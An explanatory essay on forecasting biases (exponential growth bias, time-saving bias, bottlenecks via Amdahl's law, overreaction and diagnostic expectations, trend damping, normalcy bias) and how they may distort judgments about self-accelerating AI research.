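Someone who adds the percentages for six 70% gains and six 60% losses, instead of multiplying, gets 100 + 6 × 70 − 6 × 60 = 160, which is close to the asset's average outcome of about 180. But a few very lucky runs pull that average up (twelve gains in a row would turn 100 into about 58,000), and most investors end up with far less. Ensthaler and colleagues call the failure to see this skew "skewness neglect" and trace it to the same habit of treating multiplication as addition.

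They tested this explanation on four assets, each starting at 100. Two of them could only grow.

| Possible changes per period | Most likely value after 12 periods | Value if percentages are added | Students' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| +70% or −60% | 9.9 | 160 | 87% too high |
| +40% or −30% | 89 | 160 | 70% too high |
| +7.5% or +2.5% | 179 | 160 | 57% too low |
| +80% or +10% | 6,025 | 640 | 89% too low |

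In every row, people err in the direction that adding the percentages would produce, although the 57% is not statistically distinguishable from an even split. People overestimate the typical outcome when growth swings between gains and losses, and underestimate it when growth is fast and always positive.

Feedback did not remove the error. In a version of the experiment with 68 students, Ensthaler and colleagues showed a sample outcome after each of five rounds, but 86% of the students still overestimated the asset's median value in the last round. The researchers suggest that the same error explains why some households unexpectedly lost money on leveraged exchange-traded funds, which magnify a share index's gains and losses.

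The record time horizon among AI systems cannot fall, so it cannot follow the first two rows of the table. It can grow unevenly, though, and Levy and Tasoff's model predicts that biased people then misjudge average growth. They lean towards the ordinary average of the growth rates, which is too high whenever the rates vary. Suppose the record alternates between tripling one year and staying flat the next. The growth rates of 200% and 0% average 100%, or a doubling every year. A forecaster who compounds that average would expect a 1,024-fold increase after ten years, but the true increase would be 243-fold.

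## Judging a change in the growth rate

In most experiments on exponential growth bias, people estimate how large a quantity will become if it grows at a constant rate, so the experiments test judgments of size. Whether AI research is self-accelerating is a question about the growth rate. The length of a time horizon doesn't answer it, because a long time horizon can be growing steadily and a short one can have just begun to grow faster.

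To judge an acceleration, a person has to estimate how much faster AI makes research as a whole, and then work out what the faster pace leads to over months or years. Psychologists and economists have tested both kinds of judgment, but with questions about epidemics, factories and cars rather than AI.

### Cutting the growth of an epidemic

The epidemic experiment by Schonger and Sele comes closest to testing whether people understand a change in the growth rate. In it, 227 students, about half of them in law, medicine or architecture, forecast case numbers 30 days ahead, starting from 974 cases. One group read that infections grew by 26% a day, and the other read that they doubled every three days, which is the same speed. The correct answer for both groups was about a million. The median answer was 256,000 among students given the doubling time and 15,000 among those given the daily rate.

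A doubling time makes the arithmetic easier, because thirty days contain only ten doublings, which multiply the starting number by 1,024. Even so, 67% of people given the doubling time answered too low, compared with 90% of those given the growth rate.

The students also read that hand-washing and social distancing would cut daily growth from 26% to 9%, or lengthen the doubling time from three days to eight. They estimated how many infections this would prevent within 30 days.

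| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given the rate | Median answer, given the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, slower growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases after 30 days, faster growth | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

Giving students the doubling time removed the underestimate for slow growth and reduced it for fast growth. But 87% of those students still underestimated the effect of cutting the growth rate, compared with 94% of the other group.

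The number of cases avoided is the number under fast growth minus the number under slow growth, so anyone who underestimates fast growth should also underestimate the effect of the cut. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, checked whether this explained the whole error by comparing each student's answer with the difference between that student's two forecasts. Among students who answered the question about the cut first, 66% of those given the rate and 76% of those given the doubling time named fewer avoided cases than their own forecasts implied.

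In a regression in the 2021 paper, students named about 37 avoided cases if given the rate, and 14 if given the doubling time, for every 100 that their own forecasts implied. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, because Schonger and Sele left out students who thought the measures would avoid more cases than the fast epidemic would produce. The 66% and 76% do not depend on that exclusion.

Among students who had forecast the two epidemics first, the regression figures were 69 and 81, so their answers were much closer to what their forecasts implied. Many of the students who had not made forecasts first probably did not work out the two end points and subtract. The experiment does not show what they did instead. They may have reasoned that because growth falls by about two thirds, from 26% to 9%, cases should too, although the cut avoids almost 99% of them.

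Knowing that others make this kind of error did not protect the students from it. Among those given the doubling time, 91% thought that most others had answered too low, and this belief was as common among those given the rate. Schonger and Sele compare this to an optical illusion, which people can recognise and still see. However, the students gave this opinion about other people, and only after making their own estimates. A student may have heard of the bias without thinking of it while answering, or may have thought that it affected only other people.

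### Asking for time instead of quantity

Another 232 students in the same experiment read the same growth figures and estimated how long the country would take to reach a million cases and how much time the measures would gain. The correct answers are 30 days without the measures and about 80 with them, a gain of 50 days. The median estimate of the gain was 60 days among students given the growth rate and 50 among those given the doubling time. In the first group 44% underestimated the benefit, and in the second 36% did, compared with 94% and 87% of the students who estimated cases.

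The question about time is easier partly because it gives the million, so nobody has to come up with such a large number. Errors also look smaller in days than in cases, since at 26% growth a day, a ten-day error in the date is equivalent to a tenfold error in the number of cases. But scale doesn't fully explain the improvement. Students who believed that the country would have only 15,000 cases after 30 days should have expected it to take much longer to reach a million, and most students who estimated the date did not.

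Faster AI progress can be described in the same two ways. In the earlier example, the time horizon reaches 160 hours after 16 months if it doubles steadily, and after about 12 months if each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. Someone could accurately say that the acceleration brings the 160-hour horizon about four months sooner, or that it makes the horizon about nine times as long at month 16. The epidemic results suggest that people would find the first description easier to judge.

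Applying these findings to AI is an inference. Schonger and Sele asked about a fall in the growth rate, while the worry about AI research is that the rate will rise. They told the students both rates, so their experiment doesn't show whether people notice an unannounced change. Their growth rate also changed only once, but in a self-accelerating process it keeps changing. If people misjudge a rise the same way they misjudge a fall, someone who accepts that AI progress has sped up will still underestimate future progress.

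### The time-saving bias and fuel economy

The time-saving bias is a different mistake, in which people underestimate the time saved by speeding up something slow and overestimate the time saved by speeding up something already fast. *Decisions among time saving options* (Svenson, 2008) found this bias in judgments about driving and about which of two clinics to reorganise to give doctors more time for patients.

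On a 120-mile journey, going from 20 to 30 miles an hour saves two hours, while going from 40 to 60 saves one. Time equals distance divided by speed, so a given increase in speed saves less time the faster one is already going. Svenson found that people instead compare the ratios of the speeds, which would make these two savings seem equal.

Svenson, Gonzalez and Eriksson (2014), in *Modeling and debiasing resource saving judgments*, measured the error with factory problems. In one, production line A improves from 40 to 60 units per man-month, and line B makes 80. Students had to say how fast B would have to become to save as much labour as A had.

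For 1,000 units, A's improvement saves 8.3 man-months. B already needs only 12.5 man-months, so to match that saving it would have to get down to 4.2, which means producing 240 units per man-month. The students' average answer was 107. According to their own explanations, 12 of the 29 compared ratios, which gives 120, and 10 compared differences, which gives 100.

Other students did better after practicing on a related problem with two successive improvements to a single line, where it is easier to see that the later one saves less. Their average answer to the same problem was 172, still well short of 240.

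Showing people the right calculation may not change many of their answers. Svenson, Lindholm Öjmyr and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive bias and attitude distortion of a priority decision*, asked 204 students which of two emergency rooms to improve in order to save the most doctors' time. One would go from 15 to 30 patients per doctor in ten hours, and the other from 25 to 55. For every 100 patients, the improvement saves about 3.3 doctors in the slower emergency room and 2.2 in the faster one, but 78% of the students chose the faster one. About half of the students then saw the full calculation. Of the 78 students in this group who had chosen wrongly, only 12 changed their choice.

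Students who did better on a short reasoning test, which included a puzzle about lily pads that double every day, were more likely to choose wrongly. Most students who chose wrongly gave a numerical justification, while many who chose correctly cited the quality of care or a preference for public hospitals. Good numeracy did not prevent the errors because students applied it to the wrong quantity.

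The same mistake about fuel is called the miles-per-gallon illusion. Going from 10 to 15 miles per gallon saves 33 gallons over 1,000 miles, and going from 20 to 40 saves 25, but people expect the second change to save more. In one experiment, people chose between two upgrades to a town's fleet, each covering 100 cars that drive 10,000 miles a year apiece. Replacing cars that got 15 miles per gallon with cars that got 19 would save about 14,000 gallons a year, and going from 34 to 44 would save about 6,700. Only 25% chose the upgrade that saved more. When the problem also listed fuel use in gallons per 100 miles, 64% did.

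Gamliel and Pe'er (2021), in *When two wrongs make a right*, treat the time-saving bias and the miles-per-gallon illusion as one error and show that it depends on whether people judge options together or separately. Upgrading an internet connection from 25 to 100 megabits per second saves 50% more time than upgrading it from 25 to 50. People who priced both upgrades would pay about twice as much for the larger one. When each person saw only one upgrade, those who saw the larger would pay about 24% more than those who saw the smaller, which is nearer the true ratio. Gamliel and Pe'er attribute this to a general insensitivity to size when people judge a single option, so people's answers are more accurate even though they understand speed no better.

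The same arithmetic applies to speed-ups in research. If AI cuts a ten-hour task to one hour, it saves nine hours. Making the task ten times faster again saves another 54 minutes.

### The bottleneck formula

A research project consists of many tasks, and AI does not speed them all up equally. Suppose that a project takes one unit of time, that AI speeds up a share p of it, and that this share goes s times faster. The rest still takes 1 − p, and the faster work takes p/s. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

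overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law says that the part of a project AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. Suppose AI makes eight weeks of work in a ten-week project ten times faster. Those eight weeks shrink to 0.8, the other two stay the same, and the project takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times faster. If AI makes the same work a hundred times faster, the project takes 2.08 weeks, which is about 4.8 times faster. No speed-up of that 80% can make the whole project more than five times faster, because the other two weeks remain.

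| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Once AI does part of the work ten times faster, extending it to more of the work usually helps more than making it faster still. Going from 80% to 95% of the work at ten times the speed nearly doubles the overall speed-up, from 3.6 to 6.9. The time-saving bias would lead people to favour further speeding up work that is already fast. Anthropic says that delegating AI development to AI is speeding up its work. The effect on the pace of AI progress depends on how much of the work still goes at its old speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples of such work, including handling ambiguous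 goals and waiting to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

The formula also has weaknesses as a forecast. It assumes that tasks follow one another, but *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies it to chip design, warns that real workflows are not serial. It also assumes that people do the same work as before, only faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) discusses an alternative, Gustafson's law, in which people use the extra speed to do more routine work in the same time. A laboratory might respond to faster coding by running many more small experiments, and its output could rise by more than the formula allows.

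The formula also assumes that doing more of the other tasks cannot make up for the slow ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which it partly can. If AI can do 80% of the tasks, unlimited AI labour would raise research output about 62-fold with the degree of substitution Tadepalli assumes. With no substitution, the limit would be fivefold, as in the formula. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, which could impose a lower limit.

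The same issue affects estimates of overall progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that researchers would have to work about five times faster for AI progress to go twice as fast. In the bottleneck formula, that means AI speeds up 62.5% of the process, and progress could never go more than 2.7 times faster. But the post also predicts that a 40-fold speed-up of researchers' work would make progress much more than twice as fast, while the formula gives only about 2.6 times. The guess therefore seems to allow for researchers working around some of the bottlenecks.

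A fixed speed-up raises the growth rate once, but AI research becomes self-accelerating only if the speed-up keeps increasing. In Tadepalli's model, this requires AI to take over more of the research tasks and do more research with the same computing power, both fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. His simulations produced self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of cases.

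### Two errors in opposite directions

People may therefore intuitively overestimate how much speeding up parts of a process speeds up the whole, and underestimate how much a faster growth rate adds over time. A forecaster who makes both errors can predict too much progress at first and far too little later.

Suppose that AI makes half of all research work ten times faster, and that the time horizon's doubling time shrinks in proportion to the overall speed-up. The formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.8, so a doubling time of four months becomes 2.2 months. A forecaster instead averages the speed-ups of the two halves, 10 and 1, and concludes that research goes 5.5 times faster. She then takes the number of hours the horizon would have gained without the speed-up and multiplies it by 5.5.

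| Months from now | Horizon in hours without the speed-up | Her forecast | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 65 | 35 |
| 12 | 80 | 395 | about 440 |
| 24 | 640 | 3,475 | about 19,200 |

After one year, her two errors nearly cancel, so someone checking her forecast then might conclude that she understood the process. After two years, her forecast is too low by a factor of more than five. If new ideas became harder to find, the doubling time would shrink by less than the table assumes, and her forecast would stay too high for longer.

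The forecaster is invented, and the evidence for her two errors comes from separate experiments on different subjects. The claim that people would make both errors when judging AI research is an inference, and neither experiment gives a reliable estimate of how large the errors would be.

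## When people carry trends too far

Someone who underestimates compound interest can still overestimate how much a rising share price will go on to gain. Economists have studied these extrapolative expectations mainly among investors, who report their forecasts in surveys and then act on them.

### Investors after good years

De Bondt (1993), in *Betting on trends*, analysed nearly 38,000 forecasts of stock prices and exchange rates by people without professional expertise. They expected past trends to continue, so they were optimistic in rising markets and pessimistic in falling ones. They also hedged, so those who forecast a rise left more room for a result far below their forecast than for one far above it.

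*Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) compared six surveys about the American stock market conducted between 1963 and 2011. The respondents included individual investors polled by Gallup, the finance chiefs of large companies and the writers of more than 120 investment newsletters. In the Gallup survey, a 20% rise in share prices over the past year raised the return people expected over the next year by about 1.8 percentage points. On average across the surveys, returns from a year earlier had only about a tenth as much influence on expectations as returns from the latest quarter.

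Few people, then, expected another 20%, but they tended to expect higher returns when actual returns were about to be lower. The investors Gallup surveyed were most hopeful in January 2000, when they expected about 14%, shortly before the dot-com crash. They were least hopeful in February 2009, when they expected about 4%, a month before share prices began to recover from the financial crisis. Each extra percentage point of expected return was associated with an actual return about 2 points lower over the following year and about 7.5 points lower over the following three years.

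The one-year result is too noisy to distinguish from no relationship, though Greenwood and Shleifer could reject the idea that the forecasts were right on average. The three-year result is much stronger statistically, but the Gallup data cover only about five separate three-year periods. The newsletter forecasts go back to 1963 and erred in the same direction.

Share prices are unusual to forecast because buyers have already bid them up on any good news they expect. Greenwood and Shleifer suggest that this may be why surveys do worse at predicting returns, even though they can be useful for predicting employment growth or inflation. But traders cannot cancel the growth of an AI system's time horizon by anticipating it. The surveys are therefore good evidence that people project recent experience forward, but weaker evidence that doing so would mislead them about technology.

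People may also extrapolate because they lack better information. Andries, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) showed subjects the past returns of a risky asset, along with a signal that helped predict returns in some rounds. Subjects extrapolated from past returns when they thought the signal was useless, but the same people stopped extrapolating and used the signal sensibly when they thought it was predictive.

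### Diagnostic expectations

The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed a formula for this type of error in 2018 and called the resulting forecasts diagnostic expectations. The idea is that people give too much weight to whatever the latest news has made more likely. Good news raises the chance of a boom, and people then overrate that chance even if a boom is still improbable. In a simple form,

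forecast = rational forecast + θ × (rational forecast − previous rational forecast).

The rational forecast is the best one the available information allows. The previous rational forecast is for the same date but uses only the information available before the news arrived. The difference between them is the revision that the news justifies. The number θ (theta) measures how much people exaggerate that revision, and when θ is 0, their forecast is the rational one.

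Suppose a hypothetical index of AI capability rises by 15 points in an average year, and half of any departure from that average carries over into the next year. After an average year, the index rises by 21 points, 6 above the average. Half of the 6 should persist, so the rational forecast for next year rises from 15 points to 18, a revision of 3. With a θ of 1, the diagnostic forecast adds that revision again, giving 18 + 3 = 21. The forecaster expects all of this year's gain in pace to last, when only half of it should.

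Suppose the index then rises 18 points next year, as the rational forecaster expected. Nothing surprising has happened, so the rational forecast for the year after stays at 16.5. The diagnostic forecast is also 16.5, because there is no revision to exaggerate. The diagnostic forecaster has gone from expecting 21 points to expecting 16.5 after a year with no bad news. A slow year has the opposite effect. If the index had risen by only 9 points this year, the rational forecast for next year would have been 12 and the diagnostic forecast 9.

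Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022), in *Overreaction and Diagnostic Expectations in Macroeconomics*, connect this pattern of excitement and disappointment to booms and busts in credit, investment and share prices. They cite surveys from 1998 to 2012 in which chief financial officers of large American companies forecast their firms' earnings growth. The forecasts were too high after profitable years and too low after poor ones.

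Frydman and Frydman object to treating the formula as a general rule. The formula draws on an experimental finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people judge an outcome by how representative it seems. Kahneman and Tversky explained their results with assumptions specific to each experiment, so their work does not establish that people exaggerate news in every setting.

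### Which series produce overreaction

Overreaction means changing a forecast by more than new information justifies, and underreaction means changing it by less. With real data, researchers rarely know how much change the information justified. In *Overreaction and Working Memory* (2020), Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the data themselves. Participants saw 40 past values of a random series and then forecast it for 40 more rounds, seeing one new value each round.

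The series differed in persistence, the share of a departure from the average that carries over into the next period. Persistence was 0.5 in the capability example. In the experiment it ranged from 0, where the last value doesn't help predict the next, to 1, where every change is permanent. Afrouzi and colleagues calculated the persistence that people's forecasts implied.

People overreacted most when the series had little persistence. Their forecasts implied a persistence of about 0.4 when the true value was 0, and close to 1 when the true value was 1. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who understood the mathematics of such series made the same error.

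In the capability example, if a fast year had no effect on the next, the right forecast after a gain of 21 points would be 15, but people who erred as the participants did would say about 17.4. If every change of pace were permanent, the right forecast would be 21, and they would say roughly that. The diagnostic formula gets both cases wrong. It predicts that people would say 15 in the first, because a fast year would justify no revision for them to exaggerate, and 27 in the second if θ is 1.

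Afrouzi and colleagues explain their results by the effort it takes to recall older values when estimating the long-run average. The latest value comes to mind without effort, so someone who has just seen 21 might put the average at 17 instead of 15. With a persistence of 0.5, her forecast for next year is 19 when it should be 18. Her forecast for five years ahead is 17.1 when it should be 15.2, an error nearly twice as large. Participants in the experiment also overreacted more at longer horizons.

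A chatbot can make the same error, so asking one is not an independent check. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), a language model that forecast the same types of series also overreacted, most strongly to the least persistent ones.

In the experiments on exponential growth, people's estimates fell further short at longer horizons. This is compatible with people carrying trends too far in other settings if their long-range forecasts generally stay too close to what they have just seen. A forecast near the latest high value is too high when a series tends to return to its average, but much too low when a quantity compounds.

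Self-accelerating AI research would produce a type of series that Afrouzi and colleagues did not test, with a persistence above 1, because each gain in pace would lead to further gains. If the 6 extra points in the capability example grew by a fifth every year, progress would reach about 22 points next year and 30 in the fifth year. A forecaster who expected 21 points every year would overreact if the fast year was a fluke and underreact if it was the start of an acceleration. Nobody could classify her forecast as either error without knowing the process behind the series.

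### Slow averages of hasty forecasts

The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko devised a test that works on real forecasts, where the underlying process is unknown. It compares each revision of a forecast with the error that remains afterwards. People overreact if their forecasts tend to be too high after they raise them, and underreact if their forecasts tend to still be too low. In the capability example, the diagnostic forecaster raises her forecast from 15 to 21 and the result is 18, so her new forecast is 3 too high. Someone who raises it only to 16 is still 2 too low.

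The test has often found underreaction in the average of many forecasters' predictions. But when Bordalo and co-authors applied it to individual professional forecasters, they found overreaction on most of the 22 economic and financial series they studied.

Individual forecasters can overreact to news while their average forecast underreacts, because they do not all have the same information. Suppose ten people expect 15 points of progress, and then four of them hear news that justifies a forecast of 18. Those four overreact and say 21, while the other six still say 15. The average is 17.4, which is too low. Average public or expert opinion about AI could likewise move too slowly even if the people following the subject closely are too excited.

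Forecasters can also overreact as a group. Bordalo and colleagues report that when stock analysts raised their average forecasts of long-term earnings growth for the biggest American companies, earnings over the next five years tended to disappoint. For sales one quarter ahead, however, Afrouzi and colleagues found that analysts' forecasts underreacted for most firms, though less so where sales were less persistent.

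### Early and late, weak and strong

The same group can also make both errors, one after the other. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that after an economy-wide shock, forecasts move too little at first and too far later. They attribute the slow start to information being spread among many people, and the overshooting to extrapolation.

*Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) adds that when people overreact depends on how the thing they are forecasting changes over time. The effect of an oil shock on output builds up for a while and then fades, so people who extrapolate keep forecasting a growing effect after it has peaked. Consumer prices respond most at the start, so the same people overreact immediately. An acceleration in AI research would follow the same pattern as output if it built up slowly and then hit a bottleneck. Forecasts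 could then be too low for most of the acceleration and too high just as it ended.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, conclude that people read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI progress has sped up. She then sees a benchmark result that would occur 55% of the time if progress had sped up and 45% of the time if it had not. She should now put the chance of a speed-up at 55%. If the figures were 95% and 5%, she should put it at 95%. If she answers 65% in both cases, she has overreacted to the weak evidence and underreacted to the strong evidence.

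Ten weak, independent signals that would each move a forecaster from 50% to 55% should together move her to about 88%. A person could overreact to each new AI model and still change her mind too little over a year if she judged each one separately and then forgot it. This is a conjecture about AI, though, and real benchmark results are seldom independent, since many depend on the same few models.

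Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025) built a version of diagnostic expectations, a model in which people overreact to news. In their version, people overreact more when signals are weak and when they forecast further ahead, which they say matches survey data. Long-range forecasts based on a few early measurements meet both conditions. But the surveys cover economic series, few of which compound as fast as AI time horizons have.

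### The case for flattening a trend

People often forecast a flatter trend than the one they are shown, which the psychologists Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers call trend damping. They suggest it may be an adaptation. If most everyday trends slow down, people who expect any given trend to slow down will usually forecast well. Treating exponential growth as linear would then be a learned habit that fails in an experiment on pure exponential growth because the experimenter has chosen an unusual trend.

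An S-curve shows when the habit helps. Suppose the earlier example, in which time horizons level off at 1,000 hours, continues beyond its second year. Two people forecast the time horizon four months ahead. One always adds the latest increase again, and the other always doubles the latest value.

| Latest value, in hours | Adds the latest increase | Doubles the latest value | True next value |
|---|---|---|---|
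| 20 | 30 | 40 | 39 |
| 75 | 111 | 150 | 139 |
| 393 | 542 | 786 | 564 |
| 564 | 735 | 1,128 | 721 |

Doubling is much more accurate than adding at the start, but much less accurate from about 393 hours on. Forecasts made by adding are too low until the curve passes its halfway point, then slightly too high. Someone who had mostly seen trends in their later stages would have good reason to prefer adding.

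A forecasting habit that is usually right can still fail badly on the exceptions. Suppose ten quantities have each grown from 10 to 20 to 40. Eight then level off at 50, while two keep doubling and reach 160 after two more periods. A person who always forecasts 50 is exactly right eight times, and twice her forecast is less than a third of the actual value. She is not obviously biased, and neither miss alone would show that she was. But a government that planned only for 50 would be unprepared in the cases where preparation might matter most.

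Trend damping does not justify every underestimate found in the laboratory. Keren's subjects knew that inflation would stay at 70% and still guessed far too low. They may have damped the trend out of habit, even though the reason for doing so was gone. Reimers and Harvey, like Afrouzi and colleagues, found that people project too much persistence into series that have little, so damping is not simply a preference for less change. People may learn a typical amount of persistence from past experience and apply it both to series that have more and to series that have less. If so, underestimating exponential growth and overreacting to noise could come from the same habit.

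The value of extending AI trends depends on whether capabilities are growing exponentially or are on the early part of an S-curve, which is a question of evidence.

### Predictions of cultured meat

New technologies have often arrived later than forecast. A well-documented case is cultured meat, which producers grow from animal cells without slaughtering the animal. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (Dullaghan, 2021), a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, collected 273 public predictions, including 186 that the magazine Mother Jones had compiled. Companies in the industry had made most of those 186.

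Cultured meat first went on sale in December 2020, when a restaurant in Singapore sold a chicken nugget that was about 70% cultured meat. The company behind it sold it at a loss. By the start of 2022, 90 predictions that cultured meat would be on the market had come due. Ten were right, and the other 80 were all too optimistic. No prediction made more than seven years ahead was clearly right. A few of the ten count as right only if read literally, such as a scientist's remark in 2017 that he was "at least three years from selling one".

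The sample exaggerates the problem to some extent. Dullaghan did not search systematically, and many predictions were vague. A forecast that sales would begin in 2035 could not yet have come due, so the resolved predictions lean towards early dates. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the future of technology, suggested that the sample is also skewed because people who think a technology is impossible or very distant seldom publish a date for it. The pandemic may have caused some predictions for 2020 and 2021 to fail.

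These errors are also poor evidence of extrapolation, since so little cultured meat existed that there was hardly any growth to extrapolate. Companies were trying to raise money and were judging how fast they could solve their own technical problems. One commenter, a former cultured-meat scientist, thought the problems were much harder than most people knew or cared to admit. AI companies have similar incentives when they describe their future systems, but they can point to several years of measured growth, which cultured-meat producers could not.

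Scepticism can also go too far. In 2022, Rethink Priorities published forecasts that cultured-meat production would remain limited through 2050. Manheim (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, judged the method sound but the framing too pessimistic, because ingredient costs were falling and a luxury market was emerging. *Rethinking the future of cultured meat*, which summarises two such evaluations, lists other reasons why the forecasts were probably too low, including an error in the units. It will take decades to find out whether the forecasts were right.

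Sandberg thought the cultured-meat predictions were an example of Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate the effects of a technology in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. One possible explanation he gave was blindness to exponential growth. A person who imagines steady progress towards a large change will expect too much in the early years, when an exponential has barely risen, and too little later. He also mentioned hype and the time society takes to adopt new things. The cultured-meat record is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

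### Two errors in one forecast

A person can make opposite errors about different quantities at the same time. *On the Trend Recognition and Forecasting Ability of Professional Traders* describes an experiment in which traders at a large bank and students judged the same type of price trend. They were underconfident when they estimated the probability of a trend but overconfident when they gave a range for the future price.

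Overreaction makes people misjudge the growth rate of AI progress, whereas exponential growth bias makes them miscalculate where a given growth rate leads. Suppose that time horizons double three times in an average year and that half of any departure from this pace carries over into the next year. If they double four times this year, after an average year, the rational forecast for next year is 3.5 doublings. A diagnostic forecaster with a θ of 1 expects four because she overestimates how much of the acceleration will last.

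The forecaster then treats each doubling as if it added another 10 hours. This gives 50 hours after a year, whereas 3.5 doublings would give about 113. She would sound like an enthusiast when discussing whether AI progress is speeding up, but like a sceptic when discussing what AI will be able to do next year.

| Doublings expected next year | Horizon if she linearizes | Horizon if she compounds |
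|---|---|---|
| 4 (overreaction) | 50 hours | 160 hours |
| 3.5 (rational forecast) | 45 hours | 113 hours |

Correcting only one of her errors may not improve her forecast much. If she compounds correctly but still assumes four doublings, her forecast goes from 56% too low to 41% too high. If she stops overestimating the acceleration but still extrapolates linearly, her forecast gets worse, falling from 50 hours to 45.

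## Underreaction to unprecedented threats

A forecaster who treats exponential growth as linear still accepts that something is growing. People can also doubt that a threat exists, or believe in it and do nothing. Disaster researchers call both responses normalcy bias, but the term covers several behaviours with different causes, and the best-known statistic about it does not come from a study of normalcy bias.

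### Where the term comes from

In a 1986 review of disaster research, the sociologist Thomas Drabek described disbelief as the initial response to a disaster warning. For the term "normalcy bias", writers usually cite a 1994 article by Haim Omer and Nahman Alon, who defined it as underestimating how likely a disaster is or how much disruption it will cause.

Omer and Alon may not have coined the term "normalcy bias." Its Japanese equivalent is a translation of the English, and Osanai (2014) suggests in *正常化の偏見と防災情報の有効性* ("Normalcy bias and the effectiveness of disaster information") that researchers in Japan began using the translation around 1989.

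Omer and Alon paired normalcy bias with an "abnormalcy bias", which makes people underestimate how well victims can cope. According to cbontology's *Normalcy Bias*, a short summary of their argument, authorities often show both biases when they withhold what they know about a danger. They wrongly think that the threat is unlikely and that the public could not use the information.

### The 80% figure

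Popular accounts often claim that about 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. An early version of Wikipedia's *Normalcy bias* gave no percentage. Editors later added the 80% figure and cited Gizmodo's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, which gives a figure of about 70% without naming a study.

Gizmodo adds that 10–15% of people act appropriately and another 10–15% "freak out", which leaves 70–80%. The popular figures may therefore come from subtracting two rough estimates from 100%, though none of these articles confirms that.

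Gizmodo's listed sources include Time magazine, which had published Ripley's *How to Get Out Alive* (2005), describing the same three groups. Ripley gave no percentage for the largest group, which she called "stunned and bewildered", a phrase she took from the psychologist John Leach. Leach's *Why people 'freeze' in an emergency* (2004) is about people who fail to escape in the first moments of an accident. The phrase may be older, as the psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst, whose *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* divided people's behaviour into periods of impact, recoil and aftermath, estimated that most disaster victims were stunned and bewildered.

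These works describe people who are dazed during a disaster. None measured how many people disbelieve a warning, so the 80% figure has no support as an estimate of normalcy bias.

It is also doubtful as an estimate of how many people freeze. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* cites evidence that 15% do. Ripley reports an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Johnson in which about 45% of participants stopped moving or speaking for at least 30 seconds when they had to do unfamiliar basic tasks under pressure. In *Feelings, Thoughts, and Behaviors During Disaster*, about half of the 125 survivors interviewed about European disasters said they had reacted calmly and rationally, and only a minority said they had not reacted at all. The events had happened four years earlier on average, so the survivors may have remembered their reactions as better than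 they were.

### Recorded delays

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2005) conducted more than 1,000 interviews with survivors of the World Trade Center evacuation on 11 September 2001. Ripley, writing a few months before NIST's final report, gives results from nearly 900 of them. These survivors waited an average of six minutes before heading downstairs, and some waited as long as half an hour. At least 70% spoke to other people before trying to leave, and about 1,000 people shut down their computers.

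Some of this delay came from disbelief. Elia Zedeño, who worked on the 73rd floor of the north tower, told Ripley that she had wanted someone to shout back that everything was fine. But other people stayed to help colleagues, some had disabilities, and many in the south tower were following instructions to stay put. The six-minute average includes delays for all these reasons and leaves out everyone who died, including anyone who waited too long.

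Going down the stairs took about a minute per floor, so a six-minute delay made the escape from the 73rd floor about 8% longer. Around 15,400 people got out, while at least 135 who in theory had an open stairwell and enough time did not, about 1% of those who had a way out. Gershon (2011) considers the evacuation a success and partly credits changes made after the 1993 bombing of the same buildings.

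Osanai reports that over about five years, only 1–2% of people who received landslide warnings in Japan evacuated, even though the warnings tell residents that their lives are in danger. He offers two possible explanations, one of which is normalcy bias. This figure alone is not enough to tell how many of the rest were wrong to stay, because each warning covers a whole district and a landslide hits only particular slopes.

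### Why people do nothing

Someone who freezes may fully understand the danger. When two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, the passengers on one had at least 60 seconds before fire engulfed the cabin, yet 326 of the 396 people on board died. Ripley describes one passenger, a woman who sat with her hands folded, looking straight ahead.

*Survival psychology* (Leach, 2011) attributes this kind of paralysis to a loss of working memory, the ability to hold and process information for a few seconds. Leach and a colleague tested parachutists' working memory shortly before a jump, after landing and on a day without a jump. Before the jump, novices and experienced parachutists did equally badly compared with the day without one. Leach also mentions a man with more than 2,300 jumps who died because he did not open his reserve parachute when the main one failed, though he almost certainly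 knew he was in danger. An acceleration in AI research would take months or years, which would leave people time to think, so freezing is a poor model for how they would respond.

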